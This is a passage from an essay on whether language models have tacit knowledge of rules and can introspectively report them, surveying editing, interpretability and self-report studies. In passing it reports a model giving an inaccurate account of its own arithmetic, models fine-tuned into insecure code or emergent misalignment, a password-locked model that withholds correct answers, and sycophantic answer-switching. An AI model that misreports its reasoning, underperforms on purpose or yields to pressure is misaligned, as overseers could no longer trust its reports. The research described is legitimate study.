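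Budding points out that if the network had memorised each sentence separately, editing one sentence would have changed only that sentence. She concludes that this part of the layer works as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. In her November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, she adds criteria for judging such interventions and still describes the evidence as preliminary.

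She was right to be cautious. Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The model therefore has at most one component for each direction of the fact, rather than a single component for both.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues later raised a more serious problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared where the restoration method located each fact with where an edit succeeded. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that people usually edited, yet editing succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only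 to 94.8 per cent.

A successful edit shows that sentences about the Eiffel Tower pass through some shared stage, where a change affects all of them. But an edit could redirect the answer at many points in the processing, so its success doesn't show that the edited weights were what previously made the model answer "Paris". Given Hase and colleagues' result, Budding has good evidence of shared processing but much weaker evidence about where the common factor is, or whether it is in one place.

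Other researchers asked whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Italy will also infer the consequences, such as that visitors to the tower will need some Italian, and found that it often doesn't. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights scored below 50 per cent on a test of such related facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) identifies one cause. A network works through its layers in order, and by the time it has completed the first step of a two-step question, it may already have passed the layer with the edited fact. Putting the same edit in several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, to a little over 30 per cent. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found that edits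 usually succeed but carry over poorly to reasoning in several steps, especially in smaller models.

An edited fact therefore resembles Stich's stored rule of grammar, because it produces the right responses to a narrow range of inputs and contributes little to reasoning about anything else. But the editing method may cause this isolation. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that trains models on stories containing the new facts and on questions that take several steps to answer. One model trained this way correctly answered 95.6 per cent of unseen questions on one test and 82.8 per cent on another. A fact's isolation seems to depend on how the model acquired it, and facts learned in ordinary training may be less isolated than any that researchers insert afterwards.

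### A network that learns to add

The location of one tower is a single fact rather than a rule, and nobody knows in detail how GPT-2 XL retrieves it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a simple rule learned by a network small enough to reverse-engineer.

The task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The sum of 100 and 20 is 7, because after 112 the count starts again at 0. The researchers trained a small network of the kind used in language models on about 3,800 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or 30 per cent, and kept the rest to test it. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no digits to work with.

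After about 1,400 rounds of training, the network had memorised nearly all the training pairs but failed on the others. With further training, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, improving mostly between rounds 9,400 and 14,000. Researchers call such late success "grokking".

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the final network does. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers in a way that follows a formula from school trigonometry:

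cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.

A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* using cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

One frequency isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

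The researchers checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Its performance got worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but not when they removed the others.

They also applied these interventions to copies of the network saved during training. Early on, removing the five frequencies had little effect on its answers to the training pairs, because it was answering those from memory. Later, the same removal made those answers worse. Without the intervention, the network got the training pairs right at both stages, so only the intervention revealed that the cause of its correct answers had changed.

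The general method had been forming since about round 1,400, long before the network did well on new pairs. For thousands of rounds, what remained of the memorised answers interfered with it, until the training procedure's penalty on large weights eventually removed them. Anyone judging the network at round 8,000 by its answers alone would have said that it knew only a list of answers. Chomsky argued that a speaker's performance can hide her competence, and in this case researchers could find the competence by examining the network's internal workings.

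The finished network meets Davies's conditions better than a language model's stored facts do. It uses the same machinery for all 12,769 pairs, so it is causally systematic. Each number enters as the same vector every time, which satisfies the original condition on syntactic structure. The rule reader lost exactly 25 strings when she lost the component for b, but removing one of the network's frequencies makes all its answers less secure, because each frequency contributes to every sum.

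Semantic description is the doubtful condition. The symbols stand for numbers because the experimenters use them that way, but they could stand for the positions of a wheel with 113 teeth without any change inside the network. As with the rule reader's component for b, the causes don't determine exactly what the states are about. If we accept the experimenters' reading of the symbols, the network has tacit knowledge of a rule for adding modulo 113. It can't state the rule, because it can only output one of 113 symbols.

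### Two networks, one set of answers

Quine's Danish schoolboys spoke alike but followed different rules. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same situation in neural networks. The researchers trained networks with small differences in design on modular addition. Some used the method just described, which the paper calls the Clock, and others used a different one, the Pizza.

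An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. If 18 counts as 6, then 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 7 and 11 are all pairs of hours that add up to 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie on the line from the centre to 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies on the line from the centre to 9, which is the same line extended the other way. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line. So a network can average the two positions, find which line the result is on, and read off the sum, without multiplying cosines and sines as the Clock does.

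The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The hours 12 and 6 also add up to 6, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is not on another. Unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network is still less confident about some pairs than others, depending on the difference between the two numbers.

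Both kinds of network conform to the same rule, and a list of their answers would not show which was which. But Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by looking at how strongly the networks favoured each answer and how these scores changed when the inputs were altered slightly. They also found networks that used both methods at once. There is therefore a fact about which method or methods guide each of these networks, whereas Quine doubted that there was a fact about which of two equivalent systems guides a person.

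How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock, the Pizza and other solutions are versions of a single abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining partial information from each frequency. This fits Peacocke's level of description, at which two systems know the same rule if they draw on the same information, even if they use it in different steps. A Clock network and a Pizza network may both tacitly know how to add modulo 113 and still differ in whether they use the formula for cosines.

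### Finding information and finding its use

Researchers can rarely take a large language model apart this completely, so they often use a probe instead, a small separate model trained to extract some piece of information from the network's internal activity. For example, they might train a probe on the activity produced by many sentences to classify each sentence's subject as singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity must contain that information.

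A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. The network that adds must keep track of which number it has been given, so a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to report whether that number is odd or even, although the network's method doesn't depend on this. An investigator who relied on the probe might wrongly conclude that the network has a rule about odd and even numbers. Similarly, a person's handwriting may reveal her age to an expert, although she doesn't consult her age in order to write.

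Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed in 2021 that networks trained on language tasks carry information about grammar that is of no use in those tasks, and that probes can read it. Meng and colleagues also criticise probes because their results are disconnected from the network's behaviour. Yanai Elazar and colleagues suggested addressing this by erasing the information and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

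A probe can therefore help establish that a state carries the content a rule would need. To show causal systematicity, researchers have to intervene on the network. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald did this in 2025 for a part of grammar close to the one in Anna's sentence. In questions and relative clauses, a phrase near the front belongs with a gap later on. A reader expects an object after "I know that the man built" but not after "I know what the man built", because "what" already fills that place.

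They found the part of a model's internal state that carries this difference in one construction, copied it into the model's state as it processed another sentence, and checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. They then tested whether a part found in one construction also worked in others, such as relative clauses. It worked to a considerable extent, but less well in some constructions than in others, depending partly on how common they are.

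This is the pattern Davies asked for, in which one internal factor operates in many sentences that share a structure. It also fits the later version of Chomsky's theory, which replaced separate rules for each construction with one general operation. But it isn't yet evidence that the model has the rule broken by "What did Anna meet the man who wrote?" That rule forbids certain gaps, and a model could connect question words with gaps in the same way everywhere without prohibiting any.

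### Would Chomsky accept a language model?

Chomsky's first argument that speakers have a grammar in their heads also applies to language models, since they too handle sentences that nobody has written before. But in both cases, the argument rules out only a stored list of sentences as the explanation.

Chomsky rejects the comparison. In an essay for The New York Times in March 2023, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease. He holds that children are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. If a model can learn any pattern, we can't learn from its success with English what makes English learnable for a child.

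Julie Kallini, Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered about 100 million words of English to produce languages that no community could speak. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions and reversed them in others. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, so a speaker would have to count words. They then trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English best and randomly shuffled languages worst.

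Some of these results don't count against Chomsky. Shuffling words at random destroys information, so any learner would predict such text badly, whatever its biases. The languages that require counting are a fairer test, and the model did somewhat worse on them than on a language with the marker directly after the verb. But the linguist Tim Hunter objected that the marker is four words away from the verb in the counting languages and right next to it in the other, so distance alone might explain the difference. A proper comparison would use a language that puts the marker after a whole phrase, such as the verb's object. That rule also separates the marker from the verb, but it is the kind of structure-dependent rule that human languages have.

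Two studies in 2025 used more languages and came to different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang, Tatsuya Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on twelve languages and on impossible versions of them. The models mostly learned each real language better than its altered versions, but they learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Imry Ziv, Nur Lan and colleagues used a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

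So Chomsky overstated his case if he meant that models have no preferences at all. He seems right that their preferences are weaker than children's and don't match the boundary between possible and impossible languages. But these experiments used small models of an old design, and a different design could well have different biases.

Whether a model has tacit knowledge of English depends on what is in the model after training, not on how easily it could have learned something else. Suppose Davies's rule reader could just as easily have learned a spelling system in which every third letter was silent. She would still have a component for b that produces all 25 pronunciations. Likewise, a network that would have learned reversed English equally well may still contain a common factor for English questions.

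Chomsky's objection matters more for his claims about children. He argued that children reach the right rules from very little evidence, and so must be born with some of what they need. By the age of ten, a child may have heard about 100 million words. Developers train large language models on trillions, which probably include many questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" If a large model forms such questions correctly, that is no evidence that a child could learn to form them from what she hears.

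## Can a language model report the rules it has learned?

Unlike the network that adds modulo 113, a language model can answer when we ask what rule it follows. Its answer is informative only if the knowledge that guides its behaviour also influences what it says. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge in a system from knowledge available to the system. A child who can draw a house has knowledge in her of how to draw one, but it is available to her only if she can use it for something besides drawing the usual house.

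Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a house or a man that doesn't exist. Most children aged four to six changed the size or shape of some part, or left a part out. Many of those aged eight to ten went further, giving the house wings or the man an animal's legs. She concluded that the younger children could only run through their drawing routine from start to finish, while the older ones had come to represent its parts separately and could recombine them. She called this change representational redescription. After mastering a task, a child recodes what she knows in a form that other parts of her mind can use. She becomes able to put it into words only at the last stage, so she can use the knowledge for other tasks before she can report it.

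Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of their day did not redescribe what they learned for other uses. The knowledge stayed in the weights that performed the task. It is harder to tell whether language models redescribe what they learn, because they can talk fluently about almost any skill. They may be drawing on redescribed knowledge, or just on what people have written about the skill. Most experiments test whether a model can report what guides its behaviour. A few also test whether it can use that information in another task, but none tests whether the model is conscious of it.

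### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths in parallel when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it differs from the calculation the researchers had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such help. If so, its training didn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

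The explanation is partly right, since the last digit does come from the 6 and the 9. The component that supplies that digit is also a good example of a causal common factor, because it does the same job in tasks that look unrelated. The researchers found that the model used it in a list of references to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1995. When they replaced the component with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

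The model failed to report its procedure, but people often can't report theirs either. An adult who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can't say how she retrieved the answer, though she would probably say she just remembered it rather than describe a calculation she never did. The evidence also comes from one small model, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

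### What a sentence's probability can show

It may be fairer to ask whether a model can report its verdicts, as English speakers do when they say that the sentence about Anna sounds wrong. To test this, we need a measure of the model's verdict other than what it answers when asked.

Linguists often use probability to test whether a language model has learned grammar. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. If the words of a three-word sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the sentence has a probability of 0.001. A model that has learned English grammar should generally give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than similar grammatical ones.

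Chomsky pointed out long ago that being probable and being grammatical are different things. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he made it up, but it is grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

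Hu and colleagues explain why comparing the right pairs of sentences avoids this problem. In their account, a writer has a message *m* in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes a mistake with some small probability ε. If there are *K* equally likely mistakes, then roughly

*P*(correct sentence) = *P*(*m*) × (1 − ε)

*P*(one particular mistake) = *P*(*m*) × ε/*K*.

The probability of the message appears in both lines, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. If writers make a mistake in one sentence in a hundred, and ten mistakes are possible, the correct sentence should be about a thousand times as probable as any incorrect one. This holds whether the message is common or bizarre. "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" make a good pair because they contain the same words and a writer would mean the same thing by both.

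Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. In the English tests, the models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers ignored the pairs and pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. The account predicts this overlap in scores because the pooled sentences have different messages, though some critics had taken such overlap as evidence that models don't grasp grammar.

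Sentence probabilities can therefore show that a model's behaviour conforms to a rule, but not that the model has tacit knowledge of the rule, since familiarity with fragments such as "who is tall" may again be enough to produce that behaviour.

### Asking 21 models about grammar

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared these probabilities with models' answers to questions about grammar. They used 670 pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, and 378 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The 21 models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. For each pair, the researchers recorded which sentence each model gave a higher probability. They also asked the model questions in eight different wordings, such as which of the two was the better English sentence.

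The models did well by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when answering questions. But the two methods often disagreed about which sentences were good. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was only about 0.25. If each method were right about 90 pairs in 100, they would agree on about 82 by chance (81 where both are right and one where both are wrong). A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agreed on 86 or 87, a quarter of the way from 82 to 100.

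Low agreement doesn't rule out introspection altogether, because a model's answers might still fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. But that better fit could come from similarity alone, since models with similar training have similar probabilities and a model is more similar to itself than to any other. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in their random starting weights. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict those of a near twin.

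On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from similarity alone. The researchers got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a random sequence of words.

The test is hard to pass because, if twins have almost the same probabilities, a model that consulted its own would predict its twin's almost as well. Comparisons with less similar models leave more room for an advantage, but none appeared there either. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. Their result concerns the ability to report a verdict, which ordinary speakers have. These models know a good deal about English and can answer questions about it, but their answers seem to come from something other than what guides their choice of words.

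### Privileged access

Philosophers say people have privileged access to their own minds. You can tell you are hungry without watching yourself, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) puts it, but other people must rely on your face or your words. A self-report can be accurate without such access. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses unlikely words. They regard this as a minimal case of introspection. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found that such reports follow the style of the text the model has just written, whatever the real setting is. Anyone who read the text could make the same inference, so this is not the recognition "from the inside" that Nagel asked for.

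Felix Binder and colleagues had found better evidence in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict features of the answers they would give, such as the second character. They report that a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same records of that behaviour, and that its predictions changed when the researchers changed its behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the experiment didn't control for how similar the models were. A model could also succeed by starting to work out the answer and reading off the second character. It would then be like Heal's man with the spare heart, who can predict what a heart will do because he has one to try out.

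Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when they were shown the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models did, however, predict less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

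The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued something similar about people in 1977. Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, the reasons people gave for their behaviour matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with the theories they would apply to anyone. If they were right, a model that describes itself as it would any AI assistant is making the same mistake.

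*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't readily transfer from one task to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. They are hard to interpret partly because models resemble one another, so a model can describe itself correctly by knowing what models are generally like. Researchers can address this problem by giving a model an unusual habit.

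### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as choices between lotteries, without ever describing the choices as risky. Jack Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that when asked about its attitude to lotteries, such a model answered "Risk-seeking". Models that Betley and colleagues had trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure.

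Lindsey holds that a model must have privileged access to do this. Song and colleagues suggest instead that the models had already learned from ordinary text to connect insecure code with talk of danger, so training them on insecure code made talk of danger more likely. If so, the models needn't have examined their own tendencies.

One later finding fits both views. Atticus Wang and colleagues produced the risky choices by adding a single fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. So one cause can produce both the choices and the description. If introspection requires only that a report be accurate and caused by the state it describes, this may count. But a vector that simply made the idea of risk more prominent would also have both effects, just as reading about sharks might lead someone both to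 stay out of the water and to talk about sharks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) adds that a very small change to a model is enough to produce such self-descriptions, and that they are specific to a domain.

A model's descriptions of itself can also change when its behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. Training of this kind can make a model hostile and harmful in general, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings improved after further training reversed the effect. We would expect this if the ratings depended on the behaviour. But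 a model that has learned to give bad answers might also call itself harmful as just another bad answer, without using any knowledge of its own behaviour.

### Five forbidden ingredients

The habit in Betley's experiments was easy to sum up in a familiar word. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a more arbitrary one. Agarwal trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes, but never told them about a ban. Some versions learned from 900 recipes in which a program had replaced each of these ingredients with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Others wrote their own recipes and got a higher reward the more of the five ingredients they left out.

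Before training, the model left out all five ingredients for only 4 per cent of new dishes. After training, the versions trained on altered recipes and those trained by reward both did so for about 90 per cent. But when Agarwal asked them to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and they would avoid, they named hardly any of the five. The average score was 0.16 for the versions trained on recipes and 0.07 for those trained by reward, compared with 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples of the model correctly listing all five to the training recipes made no difference to this score.

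The untrained model had no ban to report and was using these ingredients in nearly every dish, so it seems wrong to describe this as the loss of an ability to report, as Agarwal does. Surprisingly, the trained versions named even fewer of the ingredients, although they did have a ban to report.

Agarwal also asked the models what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish, and their answers help explain this result. The untrained model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93 per cent of dishes. This fell to 36 per cent in versions trained on altered recipes and to 14 per cent in those trained by reward. So the models had learned something closer to "don't write the word 'garlic'", not the rule "I don't cook with garlic". A model that follows the first rule will have trouble listing the ingredients it avoids. The listing test therefore fails Shanks and St. John's information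 criterion, because it tests for a rule that the models hadn't learned.

Agarwal also reports that the model could predict its own behaviour. When asked which ingredients it would use in a dish, it gave lists that matched its recipes on whether each of the five was present 87.8 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4 per cent of the time. Agarwal concludes that the model had access to the information and failed only at listing its constraints on request.

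The two measures differ because a model can pass the prediction test without identifying what it avoids. If training has made the word "garlic" unlikely, the word will be missing from both the recipe and the predicted list of ingredients. The two agree because predicting the ingredients is nearly the same task as writing the recipe. The listing test requires the model to state the rule. To name garlic as something it avoids, it has to produce the word that training suppressed and connect that word with its own behaviour.

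The figure of 87.8 per cent is also hard to interpret because Agarwal doesn't say which version of the model it comes from. In the same results, garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes, but a version that leaves out all five ingredients in 90 per cent of dishes must leave out garlic at least that often. The figure therefore seems to come from a model that hadn't learned to leave them out, so it is weak evidence that the trained versions could predict their own behaviour.

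### Acting on examples

Models can also learn a rule from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a set of text adventures called *Hero's Journey*. In one, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that will defeat it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. For instance, only a colossal grey weapon will defeat a ranger who is also a berserker. The model reads accounts of earlier fights and has to choose a weapon for a new guardian. The researchers also asked it to describe the rule.

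Models that described the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but some played fairly well even though their descriptions scored near zero. The link was closer among the seven human players, and those who couldn't state the rule generally couldn't complete the task efficiently.

Zheng and colleagues found a simpler explanation than tacit knowledge of the rules for some of the models' results. In one of the games, the models did best with an intermediate number of examples and got worse with more, although more examples made the rule easier to work out. Their success rate rose and fell with the chance of winning by copying a weapon from an earlier account. Like Perruchet and Pacteau's students, who mostly learned pairs of letters, these models may have failed to state the rule because they weren't using it.

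### Choosing first, reporting later

To test whether a model can report a rule, researchers need a rule that they know the model has learned and that it couldn't guess. A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues met both conditions by using random preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) extended that experiment to look for the causes of accurate reports.

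They trained a model to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each customer had five randomly chosen weights, between −100 and 100, for features like price and noise. (These weights are how much each feature matters to the customer, not the numbers inside the network.) A machine's score is the sum of its features, each put on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight. For an example with only two features, suppose Samsa's weight for price is −100 and his weight for capacity is 40. A machine with a price of 0.8 and a capacity of 0.9 scores −80 + 36 = −44. One with a price of 0.5 and a capacity of 0.3 scores −50 + 12 = −38, so Samsa prefers it. The training data contained only pairs of machines and which one the customer preferred.

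Atkinson and colleagues then inferred from the model's choices how heavily it was weighting each feature, and asked it in separate conversations to report those weights. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the customers' true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could therefore choose well before it could accurately report how it was choosing. The researchers never trained it to report its weights, but further training on choices somehow made its reports more accurate.

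They wanted to know whether the reports had come to depend on the same internal causes as the choices. The training had changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each of the model's 64 layers. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and found from the resulting losses that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first. The researchers suggest that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words can use only information present early enough. A similar experiment supports this. A smaller model reported its preferences badly when they trained all 40 of its layers, and markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences early.

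For a more direct comparison, the researchers taught one new customer at a time to copies of the early and late versions, making 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and scored the similarity between the two patterns of contributions, with 1 meaning the same pattern and 0 meaning unrelated patterns. The late-version models averaged 0.34 and the early-version models 0.08. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the late-version models, while choosing relied most on layer 49 in the early-version models.

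These figures are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapters. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. So they largely used the same parts for choosing and reporting.

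This is the best evidence so far that a model's statement of a rule can come from the same source as the behavior that follows the rule. It also looks somewhat like redescription, because the model mastered the task before it could put the knowledge to another use. But Karmiloff-Smith thought that children recode what they know spontaneously, whereas this model needed 2,000 more steps of practice. Nobody has explained why that practice moved the preferences to earlier layers.

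All the accurate reporters in the comparison came from the version with more training and all the others from the version with less, so longer training in general might partly explain the sharing. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. A model might also report correctly through some unrelated mechanism. The results are limited to adapters, with five features and a simple sum. In the Qwen3 family, only the largest model learned to report the random preferences, although all the sizes learned to choose. Two of the smaller models tended to report the reverse of the truth, which the researchers couldn't explain.

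The reports also may not be about the model itself. It may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes expensive machines, as a shop assistant learns a regular customer's tastes, and used this fact both to make its choices and to report on them. It would still explicitly know a rule that nobody had stated to it, but that knowledge would be about Samsa rather than its own workings.

### Planted thoughts and trained explanations

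Lindsey's experiments avoid that ambiguity. He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a concept such as bread, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The model couldn't infer the answer from its own text, the way models infer their temperature, because it had not yet written anything that could reveal the answer.

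*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test with 500 concepts on models whose weights are public. With the standard question, these models detected a modest share of the injections and never reported one when there was none. The ability seems to come from the later training in which a model is trained to favour better answers over worse ones. Before any such training, one model reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Detecting an injected concept and naming it depended on largely separate mechanisms.

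An ordinary test could easily have underestimated this ability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspected that this also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern responsible for refusals, one model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. So a model may have access to information it fails to report. But noticing an odd burst of activity is much simpler than stating a rule, and a planted concept, unlike a rule about relative clauses, is already close to a word.

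Other researchers train models to report their own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a single adapter trained across many models, each with its own implanted behaviour. One kind of model, for example, answers mathematics questions correctly only if the user gives a password. The adapter learns to make each model describe what it does, and the researchers then test it on models that were not used in training. The adapter works rather like a probe with output in English, and like a probe, it could report information that plays no part in the behaviour. The researchers can check the descriptions because they implanted the behaviours, but nobody can check a description of an unknown habit this way.

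There is some evidence that a model has an advantage in learning to explain itself. Belinda Li and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to explain its own workings takes considerably less data than training a different model to explain them. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but also changed how they behaved. Each model was therefore partly describing its behaviour before the fine-tuning.

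## What is the knower when a machine may not be conscious?

An English speaker who rejects the sentence about Anna is conscious of hearing it and of its sounding wrong, but she can't say which rule it breaks. If she knows the rule, her knowledge is unconscious. A language model may not be conscious of anything. In that case its states are nonconscious, like those of a pulse monitor attached to a patient who is unconscious under a general anaesthetic.

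Calling some of a person's states "unconscious" contrasts them with the person's conscious states. If a model has no conscious states, it has no such contrast. The model that learned Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines chose well for him before it could accurately report his preferences. The experiment showed only that the model became able to report those preferences, so it would be misleading to say that they went from unconscious to conscious.

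In 1995 Ned Block named the two senses of "conscious" that he had raised against Searle. He used "phenomenal consciousness" for having an experience, and "access consciousness" for being able to use a state in reasoning, action and speech. The two usually occur together, but Block imagined a blindsight patient who has learned to guess without prompting. The thought that there is an X on his left comes to him, and he can reason with it and act on it, though he has no experience of seeing the X. A language model might likewise be able to use everything it knows without experiencing any of it.

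Searle's connection principle concerns phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, a machine that can't have experiences can't know anything. Stich asked whether people can report a state and reason with it, which is a question about access consciousness. Nagel's demand for recognition "from the inside" also seems to be about access, since he meant to exclude people who learn of their own beliefs by observing themselves. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge require neither kind of consciousness. So a proof that models have no experiences would rule out knowledge only for someone who accepts a principle like Searle's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that people's habit of crediting models with knowledge and beliefs is some evidence that models have them, though other evidence could outweigh it, and that attributing phenomenal consciousness to them calls for more caution.

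But information has to be available to something, and with a language model it isn't obvious what that is.

### A rule about refunds

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that anyone who infers a mental state from a model's report must specify what has that state. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions a list of six candidates, including the weights, a single running instance, the character the model presents, and the larger system around it.

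Suppose a shop uses a language model to deal with refunds. The manager types that any refund over £50 needs her signature, and the model applies this rule for the rest of the conversation. Her message didn't change the model's weights, so the rule is only in the running conversation.

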